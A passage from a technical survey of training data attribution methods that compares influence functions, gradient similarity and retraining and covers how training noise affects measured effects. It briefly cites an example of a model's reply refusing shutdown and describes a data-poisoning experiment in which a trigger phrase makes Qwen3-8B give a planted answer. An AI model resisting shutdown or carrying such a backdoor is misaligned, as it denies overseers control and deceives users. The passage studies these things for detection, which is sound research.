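where $t_i$ is the correct answer. The divergence measures how far the loss at a new output $y$ lies above its tangent at the old output $y^s$. For the usual loss functions it is never negative, and it is zero when the output hasn't changed. If the loss is the squared error $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, the divergence simplifies to $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$. The correct answer has dropped out, leaving a penalty for changing the prediction. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, the first term is equivalent to training the model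 to reproduce its own earlier predictions.

The function makes the trained model worse on one example while keeping its weights and its predictions on the training data close to their original values. Setting $\epsilon=1/N$ corresponds to removing the example. At $\epsilon=0$, only the terms that keep the model close to $\theta^s$ remain, so $\theta^s$ is a true minimum, as the original derivation requires, even if training stopped early.

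A damped influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the exact solution when the network and loss are linearised. Bae and colleagues trained networks on a tenth of MNIST and compared the influence function's predictions of the change in test loss with three references. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | Proximal Bregman response function |
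|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

For logistic regression, by contrast, Bae and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.987 with real retraining.

Influence estimates match the proximal Bregman response function closely partly by construction, since Bae and colleagues arrived at the function by altering retraining until it met the influence formula's conditions. The experiment adds evidence that linearising adds little error in these networks. But errors that are tiny on average can still reorder examples whose effects are nearly equal. LeNet's linearisation and solver errors were each 0.001 or smaller, yet its Spearman correlation was 0.52. The correlations are also rough because there were only 20 examples per network.

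In a control relevant to the dispute over fragility, Bae and colleagues also continued training twice from the same weights, once with the example and once without it, and used the difference as the reference. Warm-start retraining without this control had correlated with the influence estimates at 0.37, 0.57, −0.14 and 0.24 on four small datasets. With the control, the correlations rose to 0.61, 0.75, 0.53 and 0.52. So part of the earlier disagreement arose because warm-start retraining mixed the effect of removing an example with the effect of training for longer.

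### Damping becomes part of the question

Damping began as a device to make the Hessian invertible. In the proximal Bregman response function, it sets how strongly the penalty holds the weights in place, and a different value of $\lambda$ gives a different target quantity. The two-document model shows this exactly. Its loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+0.01\,\theta_2^2)$. Add a penalty of strength $d$, lower the weight of a document with gradient $g$ by $\epsilon$, and minimise. Each model weight moves by

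$$\Delta\theta_j=\frac{\epsilon\,g_j}{h_j+d},$$

where $h_j$ is its curvature. The resulting changes in the query are the scores from before, $1/(1+d)$ for A and $0.1/(0.01+d)$ for B, with no approximation beyond the straight line for the document's own loss. So B's lead under light damping and A's lead under heavy damping are both correct, each for its own penalty.

Grosse and colleagues' list for the model's refusal to be shut down ranks a passage about Hal first. If the approximation is good, degrading the finished model on that passage, while holding the rest of its behaviour nearly fixed, would lower the probability of the reply more than degrading it on any other scored passage. The ranking does not establish that a model trained without the passage would have replied differently. Because Grosse and colleagues tied the damping to each layer's curvature, the penalty also differs between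 layers and between the models they compare.

One objection is that people read influence rankings to learn where a behaviour came from, and the finished model's response to a small nudge may be a poor guide to that. Bae and colleagues reply that many uses don't need exact leave-one-out effects. They gave random labels to a tenth of a small MNIST training set and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of images ranked by the proximal Bregman response function included over 80% of the mislabelled ones, and influence functions performed similarly. That supports using the scores to clean data, where a person checks each candidate. Using them to explain why a model gave a particular answer is harder, because there is usually nothing to check the ranking against.

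The LessWrong post *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out* concludes that influence functions are mainly useful in practice for forming hypotheses about which changes to a dataset would change a model's behaviour. The writer also hopes to see work that uses influence functions to predict the effect of removing data, then retrains the model to test the prediction.

### Which assumptions can be repaired

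*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa et al., 2023) examines five assumptions behind interpreting influence estimates as leave-one-out effects. These concern convexity, numerical stability, the training path, and parameter divergence, which is the tendency of the parameters of two runs that differ in one example to drift apart. Schioppa and colleagues found that most of these problems can be fixed, but parameter divergence can't.

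Training amplifies small differences between two runs along a direction of negative curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.01, so after 1,000 steps it is about 21,000 times larger. An estimate that assumes the difference stays small fails long before then. Schioppa and colleagues showed that the predictive power of influence functions fades as training continues, even when training has no randomness, and illustrated this on BERT, a language model, and on ResNet image models.

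The estimates therefore hold for a limited number of further training steps. Schioppa and colleagues found them useful anyway, since a few steps of fine-tuning on influential examples could correct a model's mistaken predictions. Their target loosely resembles the proximal Bregman response function, because limiting the number of steps and penalizing distance both keep the model near where it started. How long the estimates hold may depend on the training procedure. MAGIC later predicted the results of whole fine-tuning runs accurately, but it follows the actual updates and needs training to be smooth.

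### Behaviour, intervention and counterfactual training

Bae and colleagues explained one disagreement, between influence functions and retraining. Li and colleagues, in September 2026, extended the argument to attribution methods in general. They define influence by three choices, which together they call a specification:

- the behaviour $B$, a number that measures the query, such as its loss
- the intervention $\mathcal P$, which is what happens to the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight
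- the counterfactual training process $\mathcal T$, which turns the intervention into a new model, for example by retraining or by taking one gradient step

The influence of example $k$ on query $q$ is then

$$I(q,k)=\mathbb E\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}})-B(q;\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the trained model, $\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the model that the process produces after the intervention, and the average is over any randomness in training or evaluation. Common methods make different choices.

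| Method | Behaviour | Intervention | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Give the example more weight | One gradient step |
| TracIn and other trajectory methods | Query loss | Give the example more weight | Effects added up along the training run |
| Influence functions | Query loss | Give the example infinitesimally more weight | Re-optimise nearby |
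| Leave-one-out | Any | Remove the example | Retrain |

To a first approximation, the gradient-based scores share one structure:

$$\hat I(q,k)=-\,s_B^\top\,J_q\,R\,J_k^\top\,s_\ell .$$

The vector $s_\ell$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's outputs on the example, and $s_B$ is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to its outputs on the query. The matrices $J_k$ and $J_q$ contain the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. $R$ converts a training gradient into a change in the weights, so it depends on the training process. For one gradient step, $R$ is the learning rate times the identity matrix. For re-optimisation, it is $H^{-1}$. Damping gives $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$, so in this scheme choosing a damping constant means choosing a training process.

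Even a plain similarity score fits the definition. Li and colleagues show that the dot product of two feature vectors is the exact influence of an example, up to a constant, if one invents a suitable loss and takes one step on a linear output layer. The construction is correct, but it shows how easy it is to find a specification that almost any score satisfies, so having a specification is no evidence that a score measures what a user wants to know.

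### Exact rankings that still disagree

Li and colleagues tested whether different methods answer different questions in a setting where they could compute the answers almost perfectly. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 20,000 FashionMNIST images until the gradient norm fell below $10^{-12}$, using a penalty that made the loss strictly convex. For each of 1,000 queries they ranked 1,000 training images, then changed one part of the specification at a time.

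They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They also counted how many of the top 50 images the rankings had in common.

| Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.934 |
| Query loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.792 |
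| Removal and added weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 0.941 |
| Removal and added weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 |
| One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.384 |

The logit is the raw score the model gives the correct class before converting scores into probabilities. The hard margin is that logit minus the largest logit of any other class. The soft margin is the log-odds of the correct class, which always rises when the loss falls. Li and colleagues prove that two behaviours related in this way give identical exact rankings for any single query. Using log-odds instead of loss to compute a score therefore doesn't change the exact ranking for a one-word answer. The guarantee doesn't cover sums over many words or queries, because total log-odds can rise while total loss also rises.

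The logit and the hard margin can give the same training example influences of opposite sign. Suppose the query is a photograph of a shirt, and the model's closest alternative is a pullover. A training photograph of a coat resembles the query, and the model gives it probabilities of 0.5 for coat, 0.4 for pullover and 0.1 for shirt. One gradient step on the coat changes the query's logits in proportion to +0.5 for coat, −0.4 for pullover and −0.1 for shirt. The step is harmful by the logit measure because it lowers the shirt's logit, but helpful by the margin measure because it raises the shirt's margin over pullover by 0.3 on the same scale.

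The choice between adding weight to an image and removing it matters less than it first appears from the table. If the training loss is an average over the images, as is usual, adding a weight of 0.1 to one image is like adding 2,000 copies of it, so it isn't surprising that this ranks images differently from removing one. With small weights, the two rankings nearly agree.

In the last row, a $\tau$ of 0.043 means that the two rankings order about 52% of pairs the same way, close to the 50% expected by chance. Yet they share about 19 of their top 50 images, where unrelated rankings would share two or three. The inverse-Hessian score also included damping of 0.01, a hundred times the strength of the penalty in training. By Bae and colleagues' argument, it therefore estimated the effect of a restrained re-optimisation, and the ranking would have been somewhat different without the damping.

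A check on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 gave similar results for behaviour and training process, with a $\tau$ of 0.501 between loss and logit and 0.058 between one step and the inverse Hessian. The intervention results were quite different. Removal and added weight were nearly uncorrelated, at −0.052 and 0.060 for the two weights reported, and the signs of their effects matched for only 5% and 11% of images. A likely reason is the non-convergence gap. If the network was still improving at the time of the interventions, both measured effects would include the same drift, and reversing the sign of one, as the comparison requires, would make them disagree in sign for almost every image. The result would then mostly reflect unfinished training and would be poor evidence that removal and reweighting differ.

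### Loss, logit or margin in practice

Li and colleagues then gave wrong labels to a share of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained ResNet-18 on all of them, and used attribution to find the bad labels. They scored each training image by its estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 images with verified labels. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve when a fifth of the labels were wrong. This area is 1 for a ranking that puts every bad label first and about 0.2 for a random order.

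| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Replacing the loss with the logit moved TracIn from the worst of the three methods to the best and made LiSSA worse, so which of the two a user would pick depends on the quantity used to compare them. Retraining without the top tenth of images chosen by TracIn improved test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points when TracIn used the logit, compared with 1.06 points when it used the loss.

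The best measure also depends on how far down the list the user looks. When gradient similarity used the logit, 99.5% of the top 1% of images had wrong labels, compared with 84.3% when it used the loss. In the top 10%, the loss did better, with 51.1% compared with 38.9% for the logit. The best measure for LiSSA depended on how many labels were wrong. The loss worked best at 5% and 10%, and the hard margin worked best from 20% upwards.

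The formula shows one reason for such differences. When the model is almost certain of the correct answer for an image, the slope of the loss is near zero, so the image adds almost nothing to a total based on the loss. The logit's slope doesn't depend on the model's confidence. This would explain TracIn's improvement, but by the same reasoning LiSSA should have improved too. The framework describes what each measure targets, but it doesn't predict which will work best.

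The language model tests used Qwen3-8B, which Li and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 science questions with written explanations. In one version, 500 examples had a correct explanation and a wrong answer, and another 500 had the right answer and an explanation copied from a different question. A random ranking would score about 0.1 for either group. Four attribution methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers when they used the logit or margin of the answer, but only between 0.11 and 0.13 when they used the loss on the explanation. The pattern reversed for the mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin. The default is to average the loss over the whole response, which mixes the two and dilutes the contribution of the few words that state the answer.

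In the other version, 500 poisoned examples taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. Another 500 contained the trigger in a harmless context, with the right answer. When the trigger appeared in the first context, the fine-tuned model gave the planted answer 80.9% of the time. TracIn scored 0.872 at finding the poisoned examples with the answer logit, 0.481 with the response loss, and 0.104, no better than chance, with the explanation loss. Removing the top 500 examples in the logit ranking and retraining cut the attack's success rate to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% from removing exactly the poisoned examples. So this ranking identified data that caused the behaviour. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the attack had worked only 49.0% of the time, TracIn with the logit scored 0.464, and simple similarity between the model's internal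 representations did better, at 0.626.

### When training data depends on the model

In reinforcement learning, what a model learns from one action can change its later actions, and so the data it sees next. Measuring influence therefore involves a choice that doesn't arise in ordinary attribution. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, considers a learner that chooses between two actions in each of two rounds. To measure the influence of the first round, one can reduce its weight and either keep the second round as it happened, which Rege calls replay, or let the altered learner choose again, which Rege calls recollection.

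With fixed training data, the replay and recollection effects are the same. They can differ when the model's choices affect the data, and Rege constructs an example in which the same observation helps under one and harms under the other. He also proves that knowing every replay effect is not generally enough to work out the recollection effect. Like Li and colleagues, he holds that disagreements in this area are usually about which counterfactual is being studied rather than the quality of the estimators.

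### Disagreement with the specification held fixed

The argument that different methods answer different questions explains disagreement between methods well. Gradient similarity and influence functions differ in their training process, and on FashionMNIST, where computational errors were negligible, that difference was enough to make their rankings almost unrelated. The argument explains less well why results from a single method disagree.

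Li and colleagues acknowledge that when two methods share a specification, disagreement means that at least one of them is inaccurate. In their FashionMNIST tests, the first-order formula for one gradient step drifted from the exact result as the step grew, except for the logit, which is linear in this classifier's weights. The inverse-Hessian score likewise drifted from exact re-optimisation as the added weight grew. EK-FAC and ASTRA at the same damping approximate the same inverse, so the difference between their rankings comes from approximation.

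Whether a disagreement counts as approximation error or specification mismatch also depends on what the user declares as the target. Koh and Liang presented the influence function as an approximation to removing an example, which makes the gap between its estimate and the effect of actual removal an approximation error. If the user says the target was always the effect of a tiny reweighting, the same gap becomes specification mismatch. Disagreements caused by damping can be reclassified in the same way, since any two values of $\lambda$ define two target quantities. The view that different methods answer different questions can therefore account for nearly any disagreement after the fact. It is more convincing when a user fixes the specification first and then checks the estimate against a reference with the same specification, as Li and colleagues recommend.

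For large language models, the exact influence that a method is meant to estimate usually can't be computed. The Qwen3-8B poisoning test used the answer logit as the behaviour for every method. TracIn scored 0.872, gradient similarity 0.221, TRAK 0.193 and LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, 0.183. These methods assume different training processes and approximate them with different accuracy. The test can't show how much each difference contributes to the gaps in scores, because nobody computed the exact influence for each method.

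Some of the spread comes from randomness in training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times with different random seeds, keeping the data, behaviour and method the same. TracIn with the response loss had a mean score of 0.481, with a spread of 0.223 between runs. When they removed the examples it ranked highest and retrained, the attack still succeeded 56.3% of the time on average, with a spread of 35.4 points. Their definition of influence averages over randomness in training, so the ranking from one trained model can differ from the ranking it is supposed to estimate even if the specifications match and the arithmetic is exact.

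## The case that the quantity itself is random

In the poisoning test on Qwen3-8B, changing only the random seed made TracIn much better or much worse at finding the poisoned examples. One explanation is that the quantity a ranking estimates is itself random. Training noise, the difference between the outputs of two runs on identical data, is usually larger than the effect of any single document. A ranking of measured leave-one-out effects therefore mostly reflects noise, and another seed would produce a different ranking of the same documents.

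### How a single document gets lost

The influence formula divides every score by $N$, the number of training documents, so a typical document's predicted effect shrinks as the corpus grows. The variation between training runs caused by random starting weights and data order has no $1/N$ factor. A larger corpus may reduce this variation, but not necessarily as fast as it shrinks the effects.

Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing a certain document raises the average loss by 0.0005. The losses from one run with the document and one without it will typically differ by about 0.07, or 140 times the effect. Measuring the effect with a standard error of half its size would take 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without it.

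The effect of removing many documents at once is easier to measure than the effect of removing one, because the individual effects accumulate while the noise in each run stays roughly the same. If the effects are additive, the standard deviation of the output across random halves of the corpus is $\sqrt{N}/2$ times the standard deviation of the individual effects. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is a factor of about 110. The same attribution scores can therefore do well in a test on random halves and fail in a test on single removals. This is a likely reason LDS dropped sharply when Bae, Lin and colleagues removed single examples.

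### Scores with a spread

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, found that attribution scores are sensitive to the starting weights. They recommended expected scores, which are averages over many training runs. For removal, the target becomes the expected leave-one-out effect,

$$\bar\tau(z)=\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[m(\theta(D\setminus z,\xi))\big]-\mathbb E_{\xi}\big[m(\theta(D,\xi))\big],$$

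where $m$ is the loss on the query, $\theta(D,\xi)$ is the model trained on dataset $D$, and $\xi$ stands for everything random in the run.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, argued that the average effect of a training image is not enough, because a user also needs to know how much the effect varies. They used two datasets small enough to retrain without each training image in turn, one of 150 handwritten digits from three classes and one of 500 CIFAR-10 images. They trained ten models on each version of the data and kept each model's last five checkpoints, which gave 50 models with a given image and 50 without it. They then tested whether the average effect of each training image on each test image differed from zero.

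The table gives the average p-values for a small convolutional network. A p-value is the chance of seeing an average effect at least this large if the true effect were zero, so a high value means noise dominates.

| Data | What varied between runs | Leave-one-out | Influence functions | Grad-Dot | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Data order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
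| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Data order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

The starting weights caused more of the noise than the data order did, and larger models were noisier. When only the data order varied, the average p-value for leave-one-out effects on the digits rose from 0.025 for the two-layer convolutional network to 0.786 for a vision transformer. However, Nguyen and colleagues trained only about 600,000 of the transformer's weights. On all 60,000 MNIST images, the average p-value was 0.761 for a sample of 1,000 pairs of training and test images.

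These p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as literal probabilities. If an image had no effect and the test's assumptions held, its p-value would average 0.5, so an average of 0.692 means the assumptions failed. The formula also treats the 2,500 pairings of 50 models with 50 others as independent observations, although five checkpoints from one run are closely related.

In the main comparison, on the digits, no attribution method's scores correlated with the leave-one-out effects of retraining, even after both were averaged over runs. The methods' scores did correlate with one another, apart from differences in sign convention, and with the effect of one more training step on an image. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding that influence functions track a small adjustment to the finished model. For every method except Grad-Cos, the spread of the scores correlated well with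 the spread of the leave-one-out effects, so these methods gave some indication of which pairs were noisy.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for stable pairs of training and test images, meaning those where the training image's effect on the test image is large compared with the variation in that effect. Stable pairs were a minority but appeared in most of the experiments. Their share differed considerably between experiments and was larger when the starting weights were fixed. For the vision transformer, there were practically none. Among stable pairs, the methods agreed somewhat better with retraining, though the correlation was still weak. Noise therefore explains only part of the disagreement, and some of the rest probably arises because the methods and retraining measure different quantities.

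### Predicting a distribution of models

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) include the randomness of training in the quantity to be estimated. A training recipe applied to a dataset defines a probability distribution over models, and each run draws one model from it. The task is to predict how removing a document from the dataset changes the distribution of outputs on a query.

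Such a change can be measured in several ways. Mean influence is the shift in the average output, which is the expected leave-one-out effect. Variance influence is the change in the spread between runs. Wasserstein influence measures how far one distribution must move to match the other, so it reflects changes in both the average and the spread.

In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point moved the average prediction most, while removing a different point changed the distribution of predictions most. Removing the second point barely moved the average but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also retrained on random subsets of two datasets and ranked the subsets by mean, variance and Wasserstein influence. The top tenth by mean influence shared 47% and 54% of its members with the top tenth by Wasserstein influence on the two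 datasets, but only 8% and 11% with the top tenth by variance influence. Anyone who defines influence over a distribution must therefore also choose how to measure the change in that distribution, and the choice affects the ranking.

The distributional approach also gives a new derivation of influence functions that doesn't need a convex loss. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the weights at step $t$ change as the document's weight in the training loss falls. If we average over the random choice of batches and ignore a constant scale, each step of stochastic gradient descent updates it by

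$$r_{t+1}= r_t-\eta_t\big(H_t\,r_t-\nabla L(z,\theta_t)\big),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ the Hessian at that step. This is the same push and shrinkage that SOURCE approximates. If the weights settle into a local minimum, the bracket tends to zero, and $r$ approaches $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, which is the influence function for that minimum. The loss can have many minima. Each run ends in its own, with its own influence function, and shifting the weights of each trained model by $r/N$ gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the document would produce.

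The proof assumes that the learning rate decays at a suitable pace and that the weights end in a minimum, since $r$ grows without limit at a saddle point. It also assumes that the document's gradient has no component along completely flat directions and that every other curvature stays above some fixed positive value. Even then, the result holds only up to a part of $r$ that lies along the flat directions. In a test on a concrete-strength dataset, this part hardly affected the predictions. The correlation between exact unrolling and influence functions reached about 90% late in training. Large language models are further from these conditions because their training rarely reaches a minimum.

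Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken. They tested this with a small network on the concrete dataset. With few training runs, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing single examples was close to zero, but it approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They chose the seeds for the full and reduced datasets independently, so the agreement did not come from matching the random details of paired runs. This is the clearest evidence that single examples have real average effects and that attribution methods can find them. But the network and dataset were tiny, and the result relied on unrolled differentiation, which follows the whole training run.

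### Influence without a Hessian

A related method, the Bayesian influence function from the ICLR 2026 conference, replaces the inverse Hessian with averages over sampled weights. Suppose that the trained weights are a random draw from the distribution

$$p_\epsilon(\theta)\propto \exp\big(-\beta\,[J(\theta)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)]\big),$$

in which low training loss makes weights more likely and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Raising $\epsilon$ reduces the weight of document $z$. Differentiating the average query loss with respect to $\epsilon$ gives, at $\epsilon=0$,

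$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\,\mathbb E[m]=\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(m(\theta),\,L(z,\theta)\big).$$

A document is therefore influential if its loss rises and falls with the query loss as the weights vary. To compute the score, the user draws many sets of weights, records both losses for each, and takes the covariance. This doesn't require inverting a matrix, so flat directions don't cause a division by zero.

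For a quadratic loss, the covariance matrix of the weights is $H^{-1}/\beta$, and the formula reduces to the ordinary influence function. In the two-document model, the formula gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 10, as before. But with 100 independent draws, the estimates have standard errors of about 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B. The user can be confident that B is influential but can't tell whether A has any influence, and most documents in a large corpus are more like A.

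The method has other limits. No sampler can cover all possible weights of a large network, so the user samples near the trained weights and adds a penalty that keeps the samples there. The penalty changes the scores exactly as damping does, so the user still has to choose a constant, as with damping. The samples come from the neighbourhood of one trained model and give little information about where training from other starting weights would have led. Real training only resembles a draw from this distribution. The user also needs the loss of every candidate document at every draw, so 1,000 draws require 1,000 passes over the candidate set.

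### How noisy retraining is

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured the noise for models that researchers often use to test attribution methods in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They trained a ResNet-9 on each of 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, using 40 seeds per half. For BERT, fine-tuned on QNLI, a dataset of questions and answers, and GPT-2, fine-tuned on the Wikipedia text of WikiText-2, they used 400 halves and 20 seeds per half.

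They split the output of each retrained model into two parts. The signal is the average output for that half of the data over all possible seeds, and the noise is the run's deviation from it. Let $\nu$ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the signal across halves. If a method's predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with the signal, then their correlation with the average of $R$ retrained models is

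$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}}.$$

Noise leaves the covariance between predictions and outputs unchanged but adds $\nu/R$ to the relative variance of the outputs, which lowers the correlation. Testing on more subsets does not remove this effect. A perfect predictor has $\rho=1$, so setting $\rho=1$ in the formula gives the highest expected score for any method. The table applies the formula to each model's median noise ratio over queries.

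| Model and data | Median noise ratio $\nu$ | Perfect predictor, one retraining per subset | Perfect predictor, five retrainings per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

These are ordinary correlations. On the rank scale that LDS uses, the CIFAR-10 values become about 0.46 and 0.75. A method with an LDS of 0.6 on CIFAR-10 against five retrainings per subset would score about 0.79 against the signal itself, so a low score can be partly due to noise in the test rather than a poor approximation.

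Each ResNet-9 run started from new random weights, while the BERT and GPT-2 runs started from a fixed pretrained checkpoint. That probably explains much of the difference in noise, since Nguyen and colleagues also found that the starting weights matter more than the data order. If so, the low ratios for the two language models apply to fine-tuning and may not carry over to pretraining, where the starting weights are random.

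The ratios are for random halves of the data. For single removals, the signal variance is smaller by a factor of about $N/4$, assuming that effects add up and the noise stays the same. On CIFAR-10 this raises $\nu$ from 3.43 to about 43,000. A perfect predictor would then have a correlation of 0.005 with the results of retraining once without each image, and reaching 0.9 would take more than 180,000 retrainings per image. For GPT-2 on the 4,656 text chunks of WikiText-2, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.05 with one retraining per chunk, and reaching 0.9 would take about 1,900. These figures are rough, but they help explain why tests on single removals have given discouraging results.

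Researchers can correct for noise without averaging it all away. Vary and colleagues retrain at least twice on each subset, estimate the noise variance from the differences between those runs, and subtract it from the variance of the outputs. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimate from two seeds per subset had much less bias than plain averaging over 20. They also treat the attribution scores as random, because the scores depend on which trained model is used to compute them. By estimating how much scores vary between models, they could predict the LDS of a larger ensemble from as few as two of its members, usually to within 0.01.

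### Removing single sequences from GPT-2

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of single removals on a language model in *LoRIF*. Their method makes influence functions practical for large models by storing a compressed version of each training gradient. To check its scores, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text, then repeated the fine-tuning with 50 randomly chosen sequences left out one at a time. They used 50 seeds for each of the 51 training sets, for a total of 2,550 runs.

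To control noise, they gave the full run and the 50 reduced runs for each seed the same starting weights, data order and division into batches, except that a removed sequence left its batch one sequence short. They turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and used deterministic computation. For each of 487 queries, they averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds and the attribution scores over the 50 full models.

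The mean Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% confidence interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377), an earlier method that stores gradients without LoRIF's compression. The intervals reflect only the choice of queries, and a different set of 50 sequences might have changed both correlations by more than these intervals suggest.

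A correlation of 0.4 is well above chance, so influence functions carry information about single removals from a language model. The gap between 0.4 and a perfect correlation is hard to interpret because even 50 seeds leave some noise in the measured effects. If the noise ratio from WikiText-2 applied here, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of about 0.58. The shared seeds and the absence of dropout should have raised that maximum, but nobody has measured by how much. Because the 50 sequences were a random sample, the result is little evidence about the order of the few sequences at the top of a ranking.

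### Averages and the released model

Researchers who blame poor approximations can reply that the target is well defined even though training is random. The expected leave-one-out effect is one number for each document and query, fixed by the training recipe and the data. Training noise makes it harder to measure, but averaging over more runs brings the estimate closer to it. The 90% correlation on the concrete data and the corrected LDS estimates both support this reply. On this view, rankings should still converge, provided that every method estimates the average and uses enough trained models.

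The expected effect is the right target for a developer deciding whether to keep a document for the next training run, since nobody knows in advance how that run will turn out. But someone who asks why a released model gave a certain answer is asking about a single run. Suppose including a document raises a query's loss by 1 in half of all runs and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its expected effect is zero, so a ranking by expected effect would place it among the irrelevant documents, even though it changed the loss in every run, including the one that produced the released model.

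MAGIC's fixed-run target and the proximal Bregman response function both avoid this problem. The latter starts from the trained weights, so it has no remaining training randomness. But the developer of a frontier model may never train a second one from the same recipe, and then nobody can check which parts of the ranking came from the data and which from the seed.

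## The case that broad patterns hold even when individual rankings do not

Many uses of influence estimates don't depend on that check. A developer tracing the source of a behaviour wants to know which kinds of data matter and whether removing them changes the model, and rarely cares whether document 17 outranks document 18. On this view, changing the seed, damping or solver may reorder individual documents, but the same kinds of documents keep appearing near the top.

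Broad patterns can plausibly hold even when individual rankings do not, because averaging reduces errors that are independent between documents. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each of two kinds of document, and one kind scores 0.1 higher on average. A document of the higher-scoring kind will outrank one of the other kind only about 53% of the time, but the averages of 10,000 documents of each kind will differ by about seven standard errors. Averaging does not remove errors that documents share. If a method overrates every short document, it overrates the average of 10,000 short documents by just as much.

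Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, give another reason to prefer patterns. A ranking applies only to the training run it came from, but developers can test a property of documents on other corpora and checkpoints. If the property is useful, they can turn it into a filter that needs no further influence calculations.

### Training models with and without a property

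Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set up a test in which they knew in advance which sentences could have taught the model something. They trained pairs of models similar to GPT-2, on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and followed four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and filter the corpus to find the sentences that have it.
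2. Train one model on the full corpus and another, from the same starting weights, on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Give both models a correct sentence and an incorrect alternative, and keep the queries where only the full model finds the correct sentence more probable.
4. Score a sample of training sentences for influence on those queries, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

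The four grammatical patterns were quantifiers after "there" (English allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"), word order in questions ("Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"), words such as "anymore" that need a negative or similar context, and reflexive pronouns, which must match their subject. The facts were relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both parts, and sentences that mentioned only one part if that part was fairly rare in the corpus.

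They compared three influence methods, which were gradient similarity, K-FAC, and TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed for their web corpus. All three used projected gradients scaled to length 1. The baseline was BM25, a keyword search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and doesn't use the model. The methods scored five million sentences, plus the supporting sentences when the query was a fact. They ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct alternative minus its influence on the incorrect one.

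In most combinations of pattern, method and corpus size, this difference was larger on average for sentences with the property than for other sentences. The exceptions were gradient similarity on the "anymore" words and on reflexives, and K-FAC on reflexives. The results for individual queries were much less uniform. The table gives the results, in percent, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

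| Pattern | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words such as "anymore" | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word order | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

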